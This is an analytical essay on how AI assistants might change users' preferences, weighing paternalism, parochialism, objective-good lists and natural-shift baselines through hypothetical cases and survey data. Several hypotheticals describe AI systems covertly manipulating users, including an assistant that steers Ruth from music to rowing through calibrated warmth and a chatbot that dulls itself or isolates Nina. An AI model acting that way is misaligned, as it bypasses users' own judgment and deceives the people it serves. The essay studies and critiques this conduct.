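| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student work out the answer | 33.5% |
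| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

The last behaviour is the most relevant to Nina. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored between 89% and 94% on it, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Developers evidently know how to build an assistant that keeps its distance, though newer models don't necessarily do so. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building them that way.

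The value manipulation test shows how supporting agency can conflict with promoting goods. An imaginary user cares deeply about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers him towards the money. Anthropic's models, which supported agency most overall, did worst here with 25.1%, while Meta's did best with 56.2%. Someone who judged only by a list of goods might want the assistant to steer him towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues instead protect his power to set his own aims. But they deliberately chose harmless eccentricities, so their results don't settle what an assistant should do about a preference that is ruining somebody's health.

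It is also unclear how well anyone can score these behaviours. The researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This supports using o3 to score replies, but it also suggests that people have quite different ideas of what supports agency.

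Each test uses a single message from an invented user, so even perfect scoring would measure only the assistant's replies, not whether a real person gained or lost agency. A refusal that protects one user might leave another with nobody to talk to, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would think a purpose-built companion should agree to the relationship. They discourage developers from treating the scores as a target and recommend randomised trials of the behaviours. Such a trial could test whether people end up with more human friends when their chatbot declines to be their best friend.

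## Paternalism: overriding what people now want

A chatbot that declines to be Nina's best friend may protect her friendships with other people, but a best friend may be what she wants from it. If its developer trained it to decline for her own good, she can fairly ask why the developer gets to decide. Anyone who applies an objective standard to other people risks paternalism, which means acting on one's own judgment of what is good for them instead of theirs.

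### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), defined it roughly as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's own welfare, interests or values. Most of his examples were laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets. His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is wider. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

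- it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

The wider definition suits AI better because a chatbot rarely forces anyone to do anything. Under this definition, a lie can be paternalistic even if the person never discovers it.

Because of the condition about motives, a lot of influence doesn't count as paternalism. The video app that gave Sam a taste for gambling wasn't paternalistic if its developer only wanted him to keep watching. A company that doesn't care what happens to its users is never paternalistic towards them, but that doesn't make its influence any better.

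An AI that applies an objective standard can override what a person wants by refusing her request or by changing her preference. Changing the preference goes further. A motorcyclist who has to wear a helmet still wants to feel the wind in his hair, and he can campaign against the law. If a chatbot makes him stop wanting that, he no longer has a reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. An AI that changes someone's ends for her own good, without her consent, goes further than either, because it replaces those ends instead of only blocking them.

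### Describing, forbidding and steering

An objective standard can be more or less intrusive, depending on how people use it. An auditor can use it to describe a change as bad, a regulator can use it to forbid AI systems from causing such changes, and a developer can use it to train an AI to steer people towards something better.

Suppose an auditor concludes that Nina is worse off because she lost four friends. He may be wrong, and she may find his report insulting, but the report isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition because he hasn't interfered with her life.

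A ban restricts the developer directly and Nina only indirectly. Dworkin discusses a similar case, a ban on making cigarettes. Like a ban on pollution, it stops a manufacturer from harming other people, but people can choose to avoid the harm of smoking, whereas they can't avoid breathing polluted air. He calls the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism because it restricts some people in order to protect others from their own choices.

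Whether a rule about companion chatbots is more like the pollution ban or the cigarette ban depends on what users know. If the chatbot quietly discourages Nina from calling her friends, she can't easily avoid the harm, so forbidding this isn't paternalistic. If she understands that she may lose touch with people and wants the chatbot anyway, a ban is paternalistic towards her. A regulator might reasonably take an intermediate position called soft paternalism. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. The equivalent for Nina would be a clear warning, after which she could carry on.

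Steering can be the most intrusive of these uses, depending on the method. Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalism is wrong because it replaces a person's own judgment about which ends to pursue or how to pursue them. A chatbot that makes itself slightly duller every evening until Nina gets bored replaces her judgment in this way, whereas one that tells her why she should call a friend leaves the decision to her.

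Defenders of "nudges" say that some hidden influence is harmless. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level removes no options, and it helps people achieve goals they already have. This defence works for an AI that reminds Nina of a birthday she would hate to miss, but not for one that changes how much she cares about birthdays, because she would then judge the nudge by the goals it gave her.

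### Goods that leave a person cold

Another objection applies even to the auditor who only describes. The philosopher Peter Railton held that whatever is valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Denying this, he argued, would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the point with Ann, whose job bores her, whose family is toxic and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that these things are good for her because work, family and religion are on a list of objective goods. Likewise, if nothing could interest Nina in her old friends, an auditor who calls their loss bad for her seems to be mistaken.

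Fletcher replies that no one who has the goods on his list is indifferent to them, since they all consist partly of positive attitudes. He also argues that his theory is no worse on this point than hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people. An ascetic may avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, yet hedonists must say that any pleasure he feels is good for him. Alwood (2023) goes further in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, arguing that every theory has to allow some alienation of this kind.

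For Fanciullo, the connection is close enough if having the good involves some positive feeling. The person doesn't have to value the good itself, since babies and dogs don't seem to value anything in this sense, yet happiness is surely good for them. On this view, friendship can be good for a man who doesn't value it but has had plenty of joy and affection from his friends, while Ann's family still can't be good for her.

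This seems the most sensible version of Railton's idea, and it gives the auditor something to check. Losing her friends can be bad for Nina even if she doesn't want them back. But if she has dinner with one of them and feels no warmth or pleasure, the auditor should doubt that losing them was bad for her. Health is harder to account for, since a person can be healthy without feeling anything about it. Under Fanciullo's condition, Alice's health might be good for her only because of what it lets her do and enjoy, though that would still be a strong reason to protect it.

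Clicks can't replace this check, because people can be motivated to do things they get nothing out of. Fanciullo borrows a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, although nothing about doing so appeals to him. Someone who opens an app a hundred times a day without enjoying it is in much the same position, but the company will record her as highly engaged.

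An AI could also change what can move a person. Suppose a chatbot left Nina unable to feel anything for other people. On Railton's view, friendship would then no longer be good for her, so it might seem that losing her friends did her no harm. His defenders can answer that losing the ability to enjoy friendship was itself the harm. That is a good answer, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth being able to enjoy, which is the kind of judgment objective lists contain.

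### One mistake and a million users

Even if some things are good for people regardless of what they want, a developer may be wrong about what those things are. Dworkin quotes Mill's claim that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so "wrongly and in the wrong place". Mill reasoned that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and care more about their own well-being. An AI that has read someone's messages for a year weakens the point about knowledge but not the one about caring, because the company that runs the AI has its own interests.

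Dworkin thinks this argument supports only a presumption against paternalism, since outsiders will sometimes know better. He also finds a stronger argument in Mill, that being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise. If so, overriding Nina deprives her of something good even when the developer is right about her friends.

The argument from error becomes more serious when one system serves many people. Suppose a developer's standard treats regular company as essential, and this is wrong for the 5% of people who thrive alone. Among a million users, it would misjudge 50,000. A thousand human advisers with the same error rate would misjudge just as many, but they would make different mistakes, so someone who got bad advice could ask another adviser. Under the single standard, people who thrive alone would get the same bad advice every time they asked. Laukkonen and colleagues warn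 of such a "values chokepoint", in which the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values before anyone else can adapt the model.

Steering people's preferences is more dangerous than misdescribing or restricting them, because steering can hide the mistake. If an auditor describes solitary people wrongly, they can dispute the report. If a regulator wrongly forbids something they want, they know what they have lost and can complain. But if a developer wrongly steers them toward seeking company, they may come to believe that they needed it all along. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. A developer that steers its users can rig that wager, because the steering helps to produce their later approval.

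### Goals that the user chooses

The same restriction can be paternalistic towards one user and welcome to another. In *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, Grill (2018) observes that many or most cases of paternalism involve groups, and that philosophers have largely ignored the complications this creates. Suppose a companion chatbot stops replying at midnight so that people get some sleep. If 700 of its 1,000 users would gladly agree, the rule is paternalistic only towards the other 300. Unlike a helmet law, which has to treat all motorcyclists alike, software can apply the limit to just the 700 who want it.

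Laukkonen and colleagues would likewise let each user decide whether her assistant holds her to her long-term goals or simply follows instructions. They call holding her to goals she chose "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces the goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her.

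This answers much of the objection for people who make a considered choice, but many people will never open the settings. Many employees likewise fail to join a pension scheme when they have to opt in, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and enrolling them automatically raises savings rates even though they can easily leave. The developer's default will therefore decide what kind of assistant many people get. Laukkonen and colleagues also leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a user's long-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants.

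*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues instead that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours what people already own, the preferences they have adapted to their circumstances, and the institutions that shape their choices. We therefore have to choose between value judgments that people can see and contest and ones that companies make privately. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company can avoid value judgments by giving people what they want, but it doesn't show that satisfying preferences is as intrusive as overriding them. If a developer follows Nina's requests, it may serve her badly, but she can still make different requests, whereas she may lose that ability if the developer overrides them.

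A more modest aim is to protect people's opportunities without telling them what to do with them. *A New Theory of Value* says people should have meaningful options, be able to refuse or leave, and remain able to revise their ends. Dworkin similarly suggests that any person would want certain goods, such as health, in order to pursue her own good, whatever she took that to be. A developer that preserved Nina's ability to make friends but let her decide whether to make any would intrude much less than one that nagged her to go out. But she may lose that ability if she never uses it, and the developer might have to choose between pushing her to practise and letting the opportunity disappear. This approach therefore reduces the conflict with paternalism but doesn't remove it.

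### A smoker who asks for help

The natural-shift standard may seem safe from all this, because it doesn't require a developer to judge what is good for anyone. But it can also override what people want, as Ashton and Franklin's mushroom example showed. Joe has smoked for twenty years and asks an AI assistant to help him stop wanting cigarettes. His desire for them is 8 out of 10. Without the assistant, it would fall to 7 over the next six months, and with its help it could fall to 2. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for every point by which his desire falls, but loses 2 points for every point of distance from where it would naturally have been. If x is his desire after six months, the assistant's score is

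(8 − x) − 2 × |x − 7|.

Leaving Joe alone scores 1 − 0 = 1. Helping him as much as possible scores 6 − 10 = −4. Helping him a little also lowers the score, because each point below 7 adds 1 and subtracts 2. The assistant therefore scores highest by not helping him at all, even though he asked for help.

Whether the developer has treated Joe paternalistically depends on the definition. The developer added the penalty for users' own good, and Joe didn't consent to it. But failing to help someone doesn't always interfere with his liberty, and Joe can still see a doctor. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interfering with someone's decision-making and acting with indifference to his values. This definition fits Joe's case quite well if he has come to rely on the assistant to carry out his plans.

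The obvious fix is to measure from the change Joe requested. The baseline for his desire for cigarettes becomes 2, so helping him fully scores 6 − 0 = 6 and leaving him alone scores 1 − 10 = −9. The baseline for everything else doesn't change. If the assistant frightens Joe with false statistics until he can't sleep, or makes him unable to relax without talking to it, the penalty still applies, because he agreed only to lose a craving.

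Consent also makes the objective-good standard less paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any sensible view must distinguish good done to people at their request from good "thrust upon them against their will". An assistant that steers Joe away from cigarettes at his request carries out his own judgment, whereas one that does so without asking replaces his judgment with its developer's.

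### What consent leaves unsettled

But suppose Joe, who has read about the risks and is tired of worrying about lung cancer, instead asks the assistant to help him enjoy smoking without guilt. An exemption for requested changes would cover this request as well as the request to quit. Under the objective-good standard, the change is still bad for him if it makes him smoke more and ruins his health. His consent doesn't establish that the change is good for him, even if it shows that the developer didn't impose it.

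The timing of the request also matters. If Joe asks for help on his first day, before the assistant has mentioned smoking, his request is good evidence that the wish didn't come from the assistant. If he asks after a month of conversations about how pointless worrying is, the assistant may have produced the request. A developer could record when each request arrived and what the assistant had said beforehand, and treat requests that follow such conversations with more suspicion.

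Joe may also change his mind and, three days after asking for help, beg the assistant to stop. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he told his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. His men are allowed to ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against. Alice gave her assistant a similar instruction about unhealthy food.

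However, Odysseus only had to stay tied up until the ship had passed the Sirens. An assistant that ignored Joe for years would hold him to a preference he might have good reasons to give up. He could limit this by telling the assistant beforehand, for example, to ignore his pleas for two days and then obey him if he is still asking. The delay would get him through a craving without preventing a considered change of mind.

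An assistant should probably refuse some requests even when the user is sincere. Mill argued against letting people sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains this as restricting a person's autonomy now to preserve it later. The same reasoning applies if Joe, delighted to have quit, asks the assistant to make sure he never doubts its advice again. Refusing him would be paternalistic, but agreeing would take away his ability to notice when the assistant is wrong, and therefore to withdraw his consent.

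## Parochialism: whose conception of the good is on the list

A person can consent to every part of an AI's help and still be guided toward one culture's idea of a good life. Suppose Priya, who is 22 and lives with her parents, wants a coaching chatbot to help her mature. Its developer trained it on a checklist of healthy adulthood that gives points for making decisions without one's parents and none for doing what they ask. Priya reads the checklist, finds it sensible and signs up. A year later, the value she puts on obeying her family has fallen from 8 to 4 out of 10.

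The developer is being parochial by presenting an ideal that is common in some places as though it were maturity everywhere, but not paternalistic, because nobody overrode Priya's wishes. An auditor who never interferes with anyone can make the same mistake by scoring her change as an improvement. Paternalism can also occur without parochialism, as when a father hides sweets from his adult diabetic son. He isn't importing a foreign value if the son and everyone they know care about health.

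A version of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can expose parochialism. Suppose Tom, a student in Ohio, uses a chatbot that raises the value he puts on obeying his parents from 4 to 8, and he now wants them to choose his career. Many people who would describe Priya's change as growth would be alarmed by Tom's. They may be right about both, but they need a better reason than the fact that independence is normal where they live.

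### How philosophers justify a list

Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities is meant to apply in every country, so she has to explain why people who didn't write it should accept it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, she relies mainly on firm moral convictions, such as the conviction that rape damages human dignity, and argues that her theory fits them best. For extra support she looks at what people want, but counts only the informed desires they form when others treat them with dignity. She also hopes for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for their own reasons.

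*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) finds an ambiguity between treating the capabilities as substantive moral principles and justifying them by consensus. If consensus justifies the list, a community that rejects an item has given a reason to remove it, but if the items are sound regardless, agreement only makes the list easier to adopt.

Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaggar objects that Nussbaum's method gives the people who hold the list "final authority" to judge the moral worth of other people's voices. They can dismiss conflicting intuitions as mistaken and conflicting desires as uninformed, and nothing in the method prompts them to question themselves.

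Suppose 60 of 100 people accept an item and 40 reject it. If the philosopher sets aside 30 of those who reject it as uninformed, support rises from 60% to 86% without anyone changing their mind.

Still, Nussbaum has a good reason for not counting every desire equally, since unjust conditions often shape what people want. A survey in a village where women dare not contradict their husbands would mostly record what the husbands think. Any sensible method will discount some answers, but it shouldn't treat disagreement with the list as proof that someone is uninformed. A fairer method would exclude answers based on respondents' circumstances, such as whether they were threatened or could read the proposal, and would apply the same test to supporters and opponents of the list.

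Jaggar would keep the capabilities but justify them mainly by discourse ethics, which tests a principle by whether the people it affects could agree to it in free and equal discussion. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a justification of this kind. Sen's trust in public discussion is similar, but Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, argues that even this approach isn't neutral, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable, and that assumption didn't come from deliberation. For example, someone who thinks children should not question their parents will object to a method that begins by asking Priya to question hers.

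### Khader's thinner standard

The philosopher Serene Khader offers a partial way out in a 2011 book on development work with poor and oppressed women. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, she wants outsiders to bring only a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and to work out the rest with the women they hope to help. On her definition, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if:

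- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing;
- we believe she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader also describes mistakes outsiders make. One is "confusing difference with deprivation", or failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a good one. Another is assuming that a woman prefers what she chose, when she may only be making the best of a bad situation. Priya may have obeyed her parents because she couldn't afford to live anywhere else, so the auditor should check whether she could pay rent before he examines her values.

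This answers much of Jaggar's criticism, since the person whose preference is in question helps decide what, if anything, is wrong with it. But the outsider still decides what counts as basic and when a conversation is needed. Khader admits that people who don't prefer flourishing even after deliberation are hard cases for her. Her reviewer suggests asking whether their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. For example, Priya's obedience might make it harder for her younger sister to refuse.

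Her method also assumes that the person leading the discussion won't simply persuade the other to agree. A chatbot is a poor choice for that role, since one open conversation shifted many votes in the basic-income experiment. If Priya's chatbot discussed family duty with her and she came to agree with its developer, her agreement would be weak evidence that the developer was right.

### Scoring a change in obedience

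Suppose an auditor has to decide whether it was good for Priya to value obedience less. The answer depends on the list:

| Standard | Verdict on Priya's change |
|---|---|
| A checklist that rewards independence | Better |
| A list that includes duty to parents | Worse |
| Nussbaum's ten capabilities | Depends on whether she can choose either way |
| Food, health and physical safety only | None |

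The top two standards give quick answers, but each would seem foreign to much of the world. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Confucian traditions emphasise harmony and obligation within a hierarchy, while existentialist and humanistic traditions emphasise deciding for oneself how to live.

Nussbaum's list leads to more useful questions. Could Priya refuse her parents without risking violence or losing her home? Can she still take their side seriously, or does the chatbot explain away everything they say? The answers would show whether she is free to obey or not, but not whether caring less about obedience is itself a gain. The list also isn't neutral between her and her parents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ideal behind it as a free person who constructs her way of life with others and doesn't merely follow them. Priya's grandmother may think following one's parents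 is a large part of living well.

Khader's later work suggests a question that doesn't assume independence is better. In a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines feminism as resistance to sexist oppression, and oppression as social conditions that systematically disadvantage one group relative to another. She intends this definition to be compatible with many ethical traditions, including some patriarchal ones. In Priya's family, the question would be whether her brother has to obey too. If he chooses his own job while she has to take the one her father found, even someone who values family duty has grounds to object. If both defer to their parents in the same way, this standard doesn't settle whether her deference is objectionable.

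A shorter list leaves more cases unsettled, but more people accept all of it. Suppose that 90% of people accept any given item, and that their views of different items are independent. Then 73% will accept all of a three-item list (0.9³), but only 35% will accept all of a ten-item list (0.9¹⁰). Suppose also that an auditor can judge 15 out of every 100 preference changes with the three items, and 60 with the ten. Going from three items to ten then quadruples the number of verdicts and roughly halves the number of people who accept the whole list. In reality, people who accept one item are more likely to accept the next, so agreement would fall more slowly as the list grows.

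Communitarians, who hold that moral norms belong to particular communities, make this a general objection. They say that universal theories either have too little content to be useful or contain premises that not everyone shares. Nussbaum hopes to avoid this dilemma with a list that has real content but leaves the details vague. The vagueness does make the list easier to accept, since Priya, her father and the developer could all endorse "affiliation" while picturing different families. But their disagreement returns when the auditor has to score Priya.

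A thin list is still useful for judging some changes. If a chatbot persuades teenagers to stop eating or to give up their medicine, people almost everywhere can agree that the change is bad. But most of the preferences that AI systems are likely to change concern music, politics, friends, work and family, and we usually can't use a thin list to judge whether those changes are good or bad.

### What people report in surveys

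Surveys can show how far people's lives and values differ, and whether a developer has wrongly assumed that everyone is like its own staff. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey of flourishing, covers 202,898 people in 22 countries. Participants answered 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Without the financial questions, average scores ranged from 5.93 in Japan to 8.47 in Indonesia.

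Some patterns held almost everywhere. People with jobs generally reported higher flourishing than unemployed people, and people who remembered childhood abuse reported lower flourishing in every country where the researchers asked about it. Other patterns depended on the country. Married people scored higher than single people in most places, but 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania. In Hong Kong, people who went to religious services more than once a week scored 2.33 points higher than people who never went, but in India the difference was only 0.15. An auditor who treated a declining wish to marry as a bad sign would be following the average pattern, but could be wrong about India.

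The choice of questions also affects the results. Adding the two financial questions moves Sweden from 18th to 13th and India from 12th to 19th. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether money is part of flourishing or a means to it, so they give both sets of figures. They warn against reading the averages as rankings, since translations and the way people tend to answer may differ between countries.

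Their choice of questions shows the trade-off between content and reach. They built the index around individual well-being because people in different cultures may agree more about that than about the right kind of community or government. They also say that consensus on spiritual well-being is harder to reach. This is a reasonable way to start measuring, but a list can be parochial because of what it omits. The index leaves out much of what Priya's parents would say she is losing, and it has no question about whether she can refuse them, which is what the developer cares about.

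In National Geographic's *Happiness and wealth aren't enough*, VanderWeele says that people in the West sometimes wrongly suppose that complete autonomy will help them flourish. His claim counts against a checklist that rewards independence for its own sake. But it doesn't show that obedience is good, because people can be close to their families without obeying them.

Another survey asked people how an AI should behave, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short answers. About 18% opposed AI that tries to influence its users, a category that also included complaints about bias. Most of the others didn't mention the subject. Of the 282 people who did, 265 were against influence, 12 were in favour and 5 had mixed views.

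A developer who wants to steer people towards a list of goods should take this seriously, though it is less clear what the objectors would accept instead. Some wanted the AI to leave decisions to them. Others objected to a bias they had noticed, but the biases they named were opposites, such as a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and a "woke/liberal" one. A change that made the AI seem neutral to one of these people could make it seem more biased to another.

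### Why agreement doesn't make a list valid

In that survey, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, making it the most popular request. But some of them meant claims with reliable sources, some meant hearing all sides, and some meant unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. So these people may not have agreed about much. The researchers also had to interpret what people wrote. When someone else independently coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders' agreement was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

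People also leave out things they care about. Only one participant asked for an AI that honours elders, and none asked for one that supports meaning in life, though surely more than a few people value these things. The participants were English-speaking online workers writing whatever came to mind, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that few came from the Global South.

Better surveys would fix some of this, but even a perfect one would only show what people believe is good. People have widely accepted terrible things, including slavery, and the few who objected were right. Disagreement doesn't show that an item is wrong either, since some people benefit from rejecting it. And agreement in future surveys may partly reflect how companies trained the AI assistants people use.

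Agreement does matter for legitimacy, because a company that applies a standard to people who had no say in it treats them badly, even if the standard is correct. Surveys and public discussion can also reveal errors that the writers of a list would have missed. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, quotes researchers who say that girls in Vietnam drop out of school partly because they can't "imagine expressing their own opinions". She says such claims have become a staple of storytelling about women in the global South. An auditor who had absorbed these stories might score Priya's obedience as a lack of opinions without asking what she thinks.

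### Who writes the list for a billion people

More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, and a few companies write most of the standards for these systems. Anthropic published a constitution of about eighty pages for its model Claude in January 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI added instructions to "love humanity, be curious, be warm" to its equivalent, the Model Spec. Publishing these documents is better than keeping them secret because outsiders can criticise them, but it doesn't give outsiders a vote on the contents.

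Companies have asked the public what principles their models should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about a thousand people draft principles and then trained a model on them. The model showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. But the participants were all American, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it, though it rejected some of their proposals as too risky. That may have been right, but the company still decided which views to adopt, which is what Jaggar objected to in Nussbaum's method.

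Academics can write a parochial list too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* sensibly says that people must settle on a legitimate decision procedure before anyone applies its theory. Yet it already counts a "collective expansion of consciousness" as a form of value, which many people would not consider part of a good life.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose spreading the authority across several institutions, which would shape different base models, and other organisations, which would adapt those models for particular communities. Priya could use an assistant her temple had adapted, one from a women's organisation, or one with hardly any view of family life. An error in one list would reach fewer people, and users could compare the results.

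But somebody has to speak for each community. If the temple's elders write its list, duty to parents will probably be on it, whatever the young women in the congregation think. Governments raise the same problem on a larger scale. Chinese law requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. If every country did likewise, there would be nearly two hundred lists, but most people would still have only their own country's.

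Letting people switch between assistants would protect dissenters like Priya. It isn't neutral, because it puts her choice above her family's, and whose choice should come first is part of what they disagree about. It still seems the better rule, since a daughter who is free to leave her temple's assistant can also choose to keep it. Laukkonen and colleagues accept a similar commitment. They want to rely on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, and they admit that some cultures explicitly reject individual agency and that nobody can design an AI from "a view from nowhere".

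### Local values in the natural baseline

A developer might hope to avoid writing a list of goods by comparing Priya with the person she would have become without the chatbot. Without their chatbots, Priya would have valued obedience at 8 and Tom at 4. If both ended up at 6 instead, the natural-shift standard would record a shift of −2 for her and +2 for him. By that standard, both would be equally far from where they should be, even though they would now value obedience equally.

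A natural-shift baseline doesn't push Priya and Tom towards the same way of life, as a universal list written in California would. That is a good reason to prefer the baseline when the differences between places are harmless. But the baseline also includes unjust local values. If Priya would have stayed at 8 because her uncles beat girls who disobey, then her baseline of 8 is partly a result of those beatings.

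Priya and her father can both read a list and object to an item on it. A forecast of what she would have wanted has no items to object to, so the values of the people around her become part of the standard without anyone having to defend them.

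## Where the two standards disagree and how they can be combined

An auditor can use each standard to catch the other's mistakes only if the two standards misjudge different people, so it helps to apply both to the same cases.

Bob watches a video feed that draws him into conspiracy theories. Leila, who is 13 and has always been bored by mathematics, gets an AI tutor and starts solving problems for fun. Victor slides into gambling while using a feed, just as he would have without it. Ruth plays the viola and wants a life in music, but over a year her assistant covertly turns her towards rowing by responding warmly whenever she mentions the river and a little flatly whenever she mentions a rehearsal. Rowing will give her as much friendship, achievement, health and pleasure as music would have.

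The table gives the strength of each new preference on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Person and preference | With the AI | Without it | Natural-shift standard | Objective-good standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, conspiracy theories | 6 | 1 | Objects | Objects |
| Leila, mathematics | 6 | 1 | Objects | Approves |
| Victor, gambling | 6 | 6 | No objection | Objects |
| Ruth, rowing | 6 | 1 | Objects | No objection |

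### What the disagreements reveal

There are two separate objections to Bob's change. The first is that he would not have come to like these theories on his own, and the second is that he is losing friends and forming false beliefs about the world because of them. Either objection could fail while the other still held. For example, the measured shift would be zero if a rival feed would have converted him anyway, and he would have gained knowledge if he had stumbled on a real conspiracy.

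Bob, Leila and Ruth each depart from the baseline by 5 points, so the natural-shift standard doesn't distinguish between them. A list of goods distinguishes Leila from Bob and supports approving her change, because she has gained knowledge and pleasure and lost nothing. If she gave up sleep and friends for mathematics, the auditor would have to reconsider that approval, even though the departure would still be 5 points.

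Victor's case is less clear than the table suggests, because the feed is objectionable only under the threshold version of the list, which requires that he have enough of each good. Under the comparative version, as under the baseline, there is no objection, because the feed left him no worse off than he would have been without it. To assign blame, an auditor would have to look at what the feed showed. If it filled Victor's evenings with casino videos, it caused the damage, even though something else would otherwise have done so. The feed merely failed to help if it showed him cookery while his friends took him to the betting shop.

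If the list contains only goods such as friendship, achievement and health, Ruth has lost nothing by that standard, and an auditor who uses it has no reason to ask how she came to row. **An auditor using a list of goods cannot detect manipulation that moves someone from one life to an equally good one, unless the list counts self-direction as a good.** Some lists do. Rice's, for example, includes autonomy, and Nussbaum's includes practical reason.

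Even then, the verdict depends on what the auditor counts. Nussbaum's practical reason is a capability, and Ruth may still have all of it. She can think about her life as clearly as she did before, and nobody has stopped her from going back to the viola. The auditor can object only if his list includes something about her history, as Parfit's does by counting being manipulated as bad for people. To check that item, he has to find out how the assistant changed her mind, which he can't do by examining the life she has now.

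He should look for the difference that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes between persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past her scrutiny. The assistant could have told Ruth that rowing would suit her and explained why. Instead it relied on her liking for warmth, which nothing prompted her to question.

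The baseline flags Ruth's case because her preference departed from its natural course, not because the assistant manipulated her. It would flag the same change if the assistant had openly argued for rowing and convinced her. If Ruth had already been drifting towards rowing and would have reached 6 by herself, the same covert campaign would produce no departure, and the assistant would pass both standards even though it treated her the same way.

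Ruth's case is also hard to represent in the formal models. In the 2024 framework of Carroll and colleagues, each version of a person scores what happens in the world but can't directly score the change from one set of preferences to another. Ruth might be happy with either life and still object to someone moving her between them, and the framework has no separate way to represent that objection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score these changes could help capture autonomy and legitimacy.

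### Combining a baseline with a list

In a simple combination of the two standards, the auditor investigates only large departures from the baseline, then uses the list of goods to judge whether the person is better or worse off. This handles Bob and Leila correctly and keeps the work manageable, since most users of most systems will not have moved far. But the auditor never investigates Victor's case, because he has not moved far from the baseline. The auditor does investigate Ruth's case, but clears her assistant because she has lost none of the listed goods.

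Another option is to use the goods as a floor and apply the baseline above it. The developer must respond whenever a user falls below the minimum for any good, whatever the cause. For users above the floor, it must keep departures from the baseline small. The developer must now respond to Victor, because his debts put him below the floor. Ruth's assistant breaks the limit on departures, but so does Leila's tutor. Exempting changes that users request would not cover the tutor, because Leila never asked to love mathematics and probably wouldn't have.

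The developer could instead exempt changes that raise at least one good and lower none. Leila's tutor would then pass, but Ruth's assistant wouldn't, because moving her between two equally good lives doesn't raise any good.

| Rule | Bob | Leila | Victor | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline as alarm, goods as verdict | Objects | Approves | Misses him | Misses her |
| Goods as floor, baseline above it | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects |
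| The same, with clear gains exempt | Objects | Approves | Objects | Objects |

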